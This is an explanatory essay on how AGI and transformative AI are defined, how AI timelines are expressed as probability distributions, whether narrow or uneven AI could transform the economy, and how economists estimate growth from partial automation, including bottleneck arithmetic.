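# Whether large economic change needs AGI, and how timelines for transformative AI are built

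## What do AGI, transformative AI and a timeline mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its design. Someone who asks when "it" will arrive could therefore be asking when AI will be able to do most of the work that people do, or when AI will change the economy on a historic scale. The two dates might coincide or be decades apart, in either order. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, distinguished between them in its 2018 charter, a statement of its principles, writing that it expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI".

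### Competing definitions of AGI

The same charter gives one of the best-known definitions of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that this wording does not specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". It also does not specify whether physical work counts. If it does, no system can qualify without capable robots, because building, nursing and cooking are economically valuable. The definition is much easier to meet if only desk work counts.

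A much tighter test appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and forecasters with strong records. For the panel, an AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
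- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition demanding, since falling short in a single profession would disqualify a system. The cost condition is more lenient. A system could pass while costing five times as much as a worker, but few employers would pay that, so most jobs might be unaffected. A system that did 80% of the tasks in every office job at a hundredth of the wage would fail the test, yet it could still matter a great deal to the economy. A footnote to the same post describes the milestone more loosely, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

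Looser uses are common. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention work. According to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, the company also aims to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which makes the term sound like a consumer product. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects several more definitions. One from 1997 covers systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023, and on that scale the chatbots of the time already counted as "Emerging AGI". Two other definitions require either $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in world output. Because they define AGI by its economic effect instead of its abilities,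 they make it close to transformative AI.

Some writers would rather drop the term AGI. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, argued in a 2026 essay that it is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness mattered little twenty years ago, when people needed only a contrast with narrow systems that filtered spam or read zip codes. But AI's abilities have turned out to be jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so it may meet one definition long before another. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a PhD graduate, it would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. She suggests naming the particular change one has in mind, such as fully automated AI research,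 or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

More exact language would help, though probably less than people might hope. Sarma and colleagues agree that differing definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement about AGI. But they also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

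### Transformative AI

Transformative AI began as an attempt to avoid some of these arguments. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much attention to give to AI. Karnofsky's rough definition covers any AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the one that farming or industry brought about. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

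- It could perform, unaided, all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or over 50% of total world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

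Karnofsky originally wanted a more inclusive term than AGI, and wrote that transformative AI might not qualify as AGI "because its impact comes from a relatively small number of domains" in which it outperforms people. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, speeding up research as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Another accelerates a few especially important sciences but is limited everywhere else. He was less sure about a third, a leap in surveillance from cheap analysis of large amounts of data, and thought that whether it counted would depend on the details.

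This is only a point about usage. Whether narrow systems could in fact have so large an effect is a question for economics. The detailed version is also less purely about effects than the rough one. Its test of half the world's wages concerns what AI is *capable* of doing, whether or not anyone has put it to work, so a forecast of "transformative AI" under that test is a forecast of ability. A system that passed would be close to AGI by most accounts. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither the rough nor the detailed version strictly implies the other.

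Economists have since used the term in both senses. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI by its effects. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the definition, such AI raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) to at least three to five times its historical average. The same three economists described transformative AI by its abilities in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which introduces a volume of conference papers. They borrowed the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and explained it as millions of systems that match or exceed the world's brightest minds in virtually every cognitive field. This is a demanding version of AGI. They asked their contributors to assume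 that such a technology exists and to work out what follows, so the papers examine the consequences of AGI more than whether less capable AI would be enough for large economic change.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from an ability to its effects into three stages. *Capability* begins when a system first has a given ability, most likely inside the company that developed it. *Deployment* begins when widely used products or workflows include that ability. *Transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states can be measured at a significant scale.

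AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. In an example from the RAND paper, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045 may both be correct. The definitions above fall at different points on the path from capability to transformation. OpenAI's charter describes a capability. The expert panel's test also requires the system to be on sale, but it does not require wide use. Karnofsky's rough definition is met only when transformation occurs.

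Each AI ability moves through the stages separately, and AGI need not come first. AI that writes software can be in wide use and affecting the economy while AI that runs a laboratory does not yet exist. Transformation could therefore begin before AGI exists, if enough of the lesser abilities spread. The stage to watch depends on the decision being made. Sarma and colleagues advise that safety and security measures should track capability, since a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely available, whereas labour and education policy can wait for signs in the economy.

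### Yardsticks for economic change

A "measurable" effect is a far lower bar than a second industrial revolution, and growth rates show roughly how far apart they are. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Compounding from that rate gives the following.

| Yearly growth | Years for the economy to double | Size after ten years (start = 100) |
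|---|---|---|
| 3% (the long-run world rate) | 23 | 134 |
| 4% (one extra point) | 18 | 148 |
| 5% (two extra points) | 14 | 163 |
| 6% (growth doubles) | 12 | 179 |
| 30% ("explosive" growth) | 2.6 | 1,379 |

An extra percentage point or two of annual growth would be remarkable by historical standards. One participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, observes that US growth stayed at around 2% a year through electricity, the chemical revolution and the arrival of computers. Economists pay close attention to much smaller changes. Chad Syverson (2026), for example, discusses a rise in US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, which would leave productivity about 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise be.

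Doubling economic growth means raising it from 3% to 6% for the world and from 2% to 4% for the United States.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had already used a similar figure to make transformative AI measurable. Her draft report for Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that drives world growth to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

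Recent work has begun to cover the wide range between these yardsticks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. In the substantial path, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI, in line with earlier estimates that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. In the extreme path, growth reaches 15% a year, which the economists call transformative although it is only half of Davidson's threshold.

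Growth is an imperfect measure of transformation. World output grew by much less than 3% a year during the Industrial Revolution, too slowly to pass any test in the table. The period was revolutionary because growth sped up from almost nothing and never fell back. Electricity remade daily life but barely shows in the growth figures. Toner adds that some of the people who have thought hardest about advanced AI expect huge changes that might not appear in economic statistics, and she prefers indicators such as energy use. Two people who agree that AI will be "transformative" can therefore still disagree by a factor of ten about growth.

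### A timeline is a distribution

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. For each year, it gives the chance that AI will have reached the milestone by then. The figures below are invented for an imaginary forecaster who has chosen a milestone and is writing at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that it has happened | Average chance per year since the row above |
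|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2035 | 30% | 4.0% |
| 2040 | 42% | 2.4% |
| 2045 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 2060 | 68% | 1.2% |
| 2080 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 2100 | 90% | 0.4% |

The middle column is cumulative, so it never falls. The *median* is the date at which it reaches 50%, here 2045. The *10th percentile* is 2030 and the *90th percentile* is 2100, so the forecaster sees an 80% chance of the milestone arriving between those two dates. The *mode* is the single most likely date. It falls between 2031 and 2035, where the chance per year in the right-hand column is highest. A year-by-year table would narrow it to one year.

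The mode comes at least ten years before the median because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late, and the long tail of late dates makes the median later without moving the mode. Two people may therefore hold the same view even if one calls 2033 the most likely year and the other gives even odds by 2045. The mode is also a weak guide by itself, because each year from 2031 to 2035 has only about a 4% chance.

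The table stops at 90%. The remaining 10% covers dates after 2100 and the possibility that the milestone never arrives, and a forecast with any real chance of "never" has no average date. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asks its panel how likely AGI is before 2100, and in what year it would come if it does. Our imaginary forecaster would answer 90% to the first question and 2042 to the second, because the cumulative chance passes 45%, half of 90%, in that year. This is three years before the ordinary median. A date that assumes AGI arrives before 2100 is always somewhat earlier than one that doesn't, and the difference grows with the chance that it won't.

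A panel's headline date is usually a median of medians. Each member gives the date by which they see a 50% chance of the event, and the organisers report the middle date. Readers can't tell from this figure how far apart the members are. It would be 2045 if every member said 2045, but also if one member said 2045 and the rest were split evenly between 2030 and 2100.

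## Can AI transform an economy without being generally intelligent?

Transformative AI does not have to be AGI by definition, but it might have to be in practice. People who play down the economic importance of AGI could be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse:

- AGI is *not necessary*: less capable AI could transform the economy.
- AGI is *not sufficient*: it could exist for years without transforming anything.
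- AGI is *not a useful marker*: learning that a system qualifies as AGI would tell a business or a government little about what will happen next.

Only the claim that AGI is not necessary answers the question in the heading. Someone could accept the other two and still think AGI is necessary, because transforming an economy might require both AGI and decades of reorganisation.

### The precedent of steam and electricity

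The simplest argument that AGI is not necessary is that steam power and electricity transformed economies without having any intelligence, so AI should not have to match people before it can do the same. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies because they spread through most industries and prompt further inventions in them.

Steam transformed Britain, but slowly. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) measured its effect with growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources. He puts the delay between James Watt's improved engine, patented in 1769, and steam's main effect on productivity at about 80 years. Steam did not supply as much of Britain's power as water until 1830, and even then engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. The early low-pressure engines burned so much coal that water remained cheaper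 for many trades. High-pressure engines became profitable in textile mills only after a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Steam never added as much to Britain's yearly growth as the 0.68 percentage points that computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

Electricity had a larger effect, which came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the 1920s. It attributes 2.4 percentage points of the later figure to unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, because this let firms redesign their factories. Manufacturing made up roughly 30% of the economy, so unit drive added about 0.7 points to national growth. Electricity's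 other contributions added about 0.3 points, for a total of around one percentage point a year.

That is far short of the 30% growth that Davidson calls explosive. The precedent gives good support to the idea that AI could match electrification over decades without being AGI, but much less to anything faster. Steam and electricity replaced muscle and left nearly all the thinking to people, who may have limited how quickly everything else could grow. The argument also shows only that such a transformation is possible. Most inventions do not transform economies, and a given kind of narrow AI might not either.

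### Many specialised systems

A single narrow AI system is unlikely to transform an economy as electricity did, but many such systems together might. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) allow for this possibility by distinguishing three levels of change. Change at all three levels is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. The levels differ in how much of life they affect and how extreme the effects are.

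| Level | Extent of the change | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance or autonomous weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Better language models, or systems that learn to make decisions from recorded data |
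| Radically transformative | Large enough to alter the basic measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that do most economically relevant tasks |

The bottom row matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI; the middle row is a lower bar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think even the radical level could come from many separate services that collectively do the work, as well as from a single human-level system. They point out that historians have no clear case of a single technology causing so large a change. Changes this large came from clusters of technologies, and AI is a method that produces a cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. But they leave open how plausible these routes are, so their paper is more useful for sorting claims than as evidence for any of them.

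Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives a much fuller account of how such a collection could work. K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls it *comprehensive AI services*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient.
2. No one task requires every ability.
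3. People keep wanting new services, so there has to be some general way of producing new abilities.
4. Developing AI is itself a set of tasks (interpreting a request, designing a system, testing it, upgrading it), and AI services can take these over one by one.
5. A growing collection of services that includes the service of developing new ones could therefore do whatever a single general agent could do.

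Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A request that lands on a tile goes to an existing service. If it lands in a gap, a development service builds a new service, so the first use takes more time and resources than later ones. A service can draw on wide knowledge and still have a narrow role. For example, a translation service might need knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, even though it only turns one text into another.

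The argument depends most heavily on its fourth step. As long as development services are weak, human engineers have to fill the gaps, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations in AI to depend on human insight "for some time to come". Once the services are good enough to fill any gap, together they can do any task, which sounds a lot like AGI. Drexler agrees, writing that the "C" in CAIS is "effectively equivalent" to the "G" in AGI, and that integrated, extensible services would constitute general artificial intelligence. But he denies that this ability has to belong to one autonomous agent. His more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes the same point by describing intelligence as "a resource, not an entity".

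The relevant case is therefore Drexler's system while it is unfinished, when AI services cover perhaps half of the tasks in the economy and people do the rest. The finished system is not an example of transformation without AGI.

### Narrow systems and uneven general ones

"AI short of AGI" can mean a system that does a single job, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It can also mean a model like those behind today's chatbots, which can translate, write software and answer medical questions, but has the jagged abilities that Toner describes. Drexler's specialised services bring to mind the first kind, but the AI that most people now use is broad but uneven.

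Evidence about one type often doesn't apply to the other. If a hospital takes years to introduce a system that only reads X-rays, that is weak evidence of how quickly it could introduce a model that staff can instruct in plain English. And if broad, uneven models transform the economy, that will not show that a collection of narrow systems like AlphaFold could have done so.

If existing models transformed the economy, that might not show that AGI was unnecessary, because people disagree about whether these models already are AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, called o3 a "jagged AGI". Later that year Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a similar claim about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or at least thought it met the definition in OpenAI's charter.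 Ajeya Cotra replied in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it did not. The model could not do some useful things that people did, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. If such models had doubled economic growth without further improvement, Ball and Cotra could have agreed on what happened and still disagreed about whether AGI had caused it.

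The distinction between narrow and general systems is also blurry, because general systems can use narrow ones. A language model by itself is mediocre at chess, but one that can use the internet may download a chess program and play better than any human. A broad model of modest ability with access to many narrow tools could do more of the economy's work than the model or the tools could alone.

### Is AGI a milestone?

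In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor start from the premise that AI affects the economy only when people adopt it. Adoption requires useful products, trained workers, reorganised firms and suitable laws, and it took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. They conclude that crossing a threshold of ability will not cause a sudden economic change, wherever the threshold is drawn. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb had immediate consequences. They think AGI would be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its consequences.

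Most of this supports the claim that AGI is not sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if steam power alone were enough for an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one. In medical research, their other example, society does not let AI systems run large experiments on people by themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should not. Under that restriction, no system could do all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it was.

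Their case that AGI is not a useful marker needs a further step, about definitions, which they sort into three kinds:

- A definition based on *effects*, as they class the one in OpenAI's charter, describes the state of the world and not just the system. Nobody can check it until adoption has run its course.
- A definition based on *inner workings*, such as whether the system truly understands cause and effect, is very hard to test from the outside.
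- A definition based on *test performance* is easy to check, but developers can build systems that do well on the tests without being of much use.

To be a good marker, a definition of AGI would have to let people check on the day of release whether a system qualifies, and predict what follows. Narayanan and Kapoor find no definition that does both. This seems right for an employer or a finance ministry. The two make one exception, accepting that AI able to improve itself without limit could have some sudden effects, and they want early warning of it. But a system could be AGI without this ability, or have it without being AGI, so the AGI label would be a poor warning.

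None of this makes AGI necessary, and the two writers do not think it is. Because AI is so uneven, they expect its transformative effects to appear "long before it is fully humanlike". They are less sure how large those effects will be. Asked whether AGI could eventually produce growth of 10% a year, they answer "maybe" and add that the weakest sector will hold back the rest.

Critics have mostly responded to the same pair's longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which makes the argument about slow adoption in more detail. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts much of what they say about speed, including that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it disputes that slow adoption makes AI an ordinary technology. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and that a change that begins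 gradually can still end up larger than any before it. It also doubts that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, because earlier technologies gave human minds better tools, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself.

The objection somewhat weakens the case for using history to limit how much AI will eventually change. It is less effective against the claim that no threshold will bring *sudden* effects, which can be true even if the eventual effects are enormous. The objection could also apply to speed, although the reply doesn't develop this point. Sufficiently capable AI might help a firm reorganise, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If so, future delays would be shorter than past ones.

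### What a general worker would add

The best argument that AGI is necessary is that specialised systems are expensive to fit to their uses. Each one needs its own data, software and testing, and developers pay most of this cost even if few people use the system. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes a passage from Narayanan and Kapoor saying that even social media recommendation systems, which rely on fairly general learning methods, come with about a million lines of other code.

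Suppose, for illustration, that fitting a system to a task costs $5 million, and that the system then saves $50,000 a year for each worker it replaces. If 50 people do the task, the system pays for itself in two years. If five people do it, that takes 20 years, and by then the task has probably changed. Economies contain many tasks that only a few people do. Now suppose an AI worker could learn any job from a few weeks of instruction, at a cost of $20,000. It would pay for itself within five months, even in a job that only one person does. Specialised systems would therefore automate the common tasks and leave many rare ones to people, while a general AI worker could do both.

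This argument's strength depends on how expensive the fitting remains, and AI is making software cheaper. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. This resembles the development service in Drexler's scheme, although software is a favourable case because programmers can test it quickly and mistakes are usually easy to fix. Claude Code also relies on a broad model, so building cheap specialised systems may turn out to require something fairly general.

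Some economic effects seem to require general AI, however easily specialised systems can be fitted to particular tasks. The clearest example is the replacement of all human labour. As Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, when machines take over people's tasks, people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. To replace them entirely, AI would have to learn new kinds of work at least as fast as people do. Another example is a "self-sufficient AI population", the milestone that Cotra prefers to AGI, in which AI systems, robots and factories could keep making more AI indefinitely if every human died. They would have to mine quartz, make chips, repair power stations and find substitutes for whatever ran out. A collection of specialised systems might manage this, but only if it could deal with almost anything, which would make the collection general in Drexler's sense.

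The answer depends on the size of the change. AI almost certainly does not need to be AGI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but it probably does to make human workers unnecessary. Growth of 10% or 30% a year lies somewhere between the two, and whether it requires AGI depends on how much the tasks left to people would hold back the rest of the economy.

### Must AI learn inside real organisations?

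How much work this fitting takes depends in turn on how AI learns, the main subject of *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate between Cotra and Narayanan. Narayanan argued that an AI system must learn to handle unusual cases, and that much of this learning has to take place "within real organizations doing real tasks". This limits the pace because the data take time to collect and people may not want to be test subjects while the system is still making mistakes. The problem is worst where mistakes do the most damage. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than ones that shop online, since a flawed report does less damage than a wrong purchase.

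Cotra thought that AI companies might avoid most of this. A system could practise on games, computer code, simulated environments and work inside the AI company itself, and then apply what it had learned to other work. In her purely illustrative example, a system that had done ten million practice runs on video games might need only 10,000 examples of real work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Most of the advantage that a general worker has over specialised systems comes from reducing the need for real-world data in this way.

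Narayanan and Cotra also disagreed about why AI agents were unreliable. Narayanan expected the gap between capability and reliability to take a long time to close, though he allowed that it might close sooner. Cotra suspected that agents lacked one or two abilities, above all noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. If she is right, progress could look slow for years and then speed up across many jobs at once.

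Unusually, Narayanan said what would change his mind:

- A system that learned some real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- An agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but too slowly and expensively to sell. He did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- A general personal assistant, arriving in 2025 or 2026, that could book flights and send emails well enough for people to want to use it.
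- Evidence from inside AI companies that they were letting AI systems lead teams and move large sums of money.

These are much better tests than asking whether a system is AGI, because each bears on how much AI needs to be fitted to each task. But some are more informative than others. An assistant that books flights might succeed because it was trained heavily on flight bookings, which would fit Narayanan's view. A system that drafted good legal complaints with almost no legal training would be far harder for him to explain.

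Even if Cotra is right about learning, the wider economy might change slowly. Narayanan predicted that the effects outside AI companies would be gradual whatever happened inside them. Cotra replied that he was thinking about when AI would take over the last job, which depends on the most cautious employers in fields like medicine and law, while she was thinking about where the first drastic consequences would appear. She expected that AI companies might use their systems mainly to speed up AI research and put off most other uses, so a very large effect could begin in one industry while most others had barely changed.

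### Facts and words

Much of this argument would continue if everyone stopped using the word AGI, because it is partly about factual questions. These include whether skills learned in simulation carry over to a law firm, how much it costs to fit a system to a rare task, and whether AI is enough like electricity for the history of electricity to be a guide. Experiments could settle the question about simulation fairly soon, but the comparison with electricity may remain open until the effects of AI are visible.

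Other disagreements are only about terminology. Drexler and someone who expects a single general agent might predict that AI will do the same work by the same date, but disagree about whether to call the result one intelligence or many services. They would still have a factual disagreement about which design is safer or easier to build. The dispute over whether o3 was AGI is also mostly about terminology. Cowen was willing to use the term AGI in 2025, but in 2026 he told an audience at Google DeepMind that he was not convinced the concept was well defined. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), he accepts that very powerful AI is possible but describes "a continuum rather than a discrete point".

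Whether AGI is a useful marker depends partly on what one wants to predict. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, so she wants a milestone based on whether AI could survive without people. An economist would do better to track how much time and money it takes to teach an AI system an unfamiliar job, and how quickly both fall.

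## How much growth follows if AI does only part of the work?

If a firm spends $100, of which $30 goes on tasks that AI makes 40% cheaper, it saves $12. The same arithmetic, scaled up to a whole economy, is the usual way to estimate what partial automation is worth:

*productivity gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks*

Economists call this a version of Hulten's theorem. It takes only two numbers, and neither depends on whether the AI is generally intelligent.

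### The cost-saving sum

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, working paper 2024) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He started from a finding that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, and assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI on a little under a quarter of these, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 15% on those tasks, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the decade, which is roughly how much an economy growing by 2% a year grows in four months.

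Both inputs are out of date. The profitability figure came from a study of computer vision, where a firm has to pay to fit a system to each use, but a worker can now try a general model on an unfamiliar task for almost nothing. The cost-saving figure came from experiments with early AI assistants, which helped people write documents or answer customers but could rarely finish a job alone. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's formula but re-estimates both inputs from newer studies and counts a wider range of occupations as affected. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel had already questioned some of his choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a *year*, about ten times his figure, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

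If AI affected 30% of tasks and saved 40% on each, productivity would rise by 12%, or about 1.1% a year over ten years. The inputs are round numbers, but the result is close to an estimate based on how people actually use AI. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) used 100,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. The paper weighted each task by its share of US wages and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample. It estimated that if the whole economy adopted the models of the time over ten years, annual labour productivity growth would be 1.8 percentage points higher. That figure includes the effect of the extra equipment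 that firms would buy; without it, the gain is about 1.1 points a year in total factor productivity.

Claude had no data on how long people spent checking and correcting its work afterwards. Controlled trials have mostly found smaller time savings, with results ranging from a 56% saving to a net loss of time. In January 2026 Anthropic revised the estimate, using a million conversations and multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate on the task. The estimated gain fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for people using the chatbot, and to 1.0 for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. These gains are equivalent to 0.6 or 0.7 points a year in total factor productivity, close to Aghion and Bunel's figure.

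The choice of which tasks to count creates a larger uncertainty. The researchers explain in a footnote to the revision that they left out tasks that appeared fewer than 200 times in the million conversations, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced their earlier result. If they had included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate before the correction for failures would have been about 5 points a year. How much AI adds therefore depends heavily on whether a few recorded uses of AI for a task mean that everyone who does the task could save as much time.

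The sum is best read as an estimate of what happens when existing work becomes cheaper and little else changes. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay, objects that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but set aside the most important ones, especially its effects on research. It argues that productivity growth might double if more scientific fields could turn computing power into discoveries. Anthropic's researchers likewise excluded faster innovation, better models and the reorganisation of firms, which has historically brought the largest gains.

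### Bottleneck tasks

The sum works well for small changes. For large ones, the tasks that AI has not made cheaper matter more. A teacher who uses AI to plan lessons in half the time still has to teach for the same number of hours. Classroom teaching is a *bottleneck task*, one that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

The economist Matt Clancy gave this example when he debated explosive growth with Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, in Asterisk. Suppose that technological progress requires many tasks, all of them essential, and machines take over half of them. If the people who used to do those tasks stop working, progress is no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If they retrain for the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice as many workers and progress is twice as fast.

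In Clancy's example, doing more of one task can never make up for doing less of another, but in practice it often can, up to a point. A hospital with unlimited free scans needs fewer exploratory operations, though it still needs some surgeons. The *elasticity of substitution* (*s*) measures how easily one task's output replaces another's. At *s* = 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one steering wheel. Between 0 and 1, doing more of some tasks raises total output, but the scarce tasks still limit it. At 1 or above, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited.

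Suppose that a share *a* of tasks becomes practically free and all workers move to the rest. For *s* below 1, output then multiplies by

(1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − *s*))

The derivation starts with an economy of many equally important tasks. Workers are spread evenly across them, so that the economy completes one unit of each task and total output is also one. The standard formula for total output is the average of *y*^((*s* − 1)/*s*) across all tasks, raised to the power *s*/(*s* − 1), where *y* is the amount of a given task that the economy completes.

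1. AI makes a share *a* of the tasks practically free, so their *y* becomes enormous. The exponent (*s* − 1)/*s* is negative, which means that these tasks now add almost nothing to the average.
2. The workers crowd into the remaining share, 1 − *a*. Each of these tasks has 1/(1 − *a*) times as many workers as before, so its *y* rises from 1 to 1/(1 − *a*).
3. The average is now (1 − *a*) × (1/(1 − *a*))^((*s* − 1)/*s*), which simplifies to (1 − *a*)^(1/*s*).
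4. Raising this to the power *s*/(*s* − 1) gives the result above.

When *s* is 0, output equals the amount of the scarcest task, so the second step gives the answer, 1/(1 − *a*). This part of the gain comes from moving the workers. Any further gain comes from using more of the free tasks. If nobody changes jobs, only that further gain remains, and the exponent shrinks to −*s*/(1 − *s*). The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

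| Share of tasks that becomes free | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.3, nobody changes jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 7.2 |

Whether people can change jobs matters at least as much as the elasticity. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, use the last column's assumption for their best-known examples. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and they calculate that an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by only 2% at *s* = 0.5. Infinite productivity in cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP would raise it by 18% at *s* = 0.3. But if all the workers and equipment this freed could be just as useful in the rest of the economy, the formula gives 78%. The true figure is probably between 18% and 78%, since an accountant can retrain fairly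 quickly as a carer but not as a surgeon.

Nobody knows the elasticity precisely. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, while Epoch AI cites one of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Both cited estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, which is related but not the same. If half of all tasks become free and all workers can move to the rest, output rises to 2.7 times its original level with an elasticity of 0.3, and to ten times with 0.7. Bottlenecks also reduce the more modest gains in Anthropic's revision. With an elasticity of 0.5 among the tasks within each occupation, the original 1.8 points a year falls to between 0.7 and 0.9. Also correcting for failed tasks gives 0.8 for the chatbot and 0.6 for businesses' own software.

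Two other assumptions in the formula push its growth estimate up. The first is that automated work is practically free, but AI needs chips, electricity and often robots, and a shortage of any of these would be another bottleneck. The second is that displaced workers are as productive in their new jobs as anyone else.

### A higher level or faster growth?

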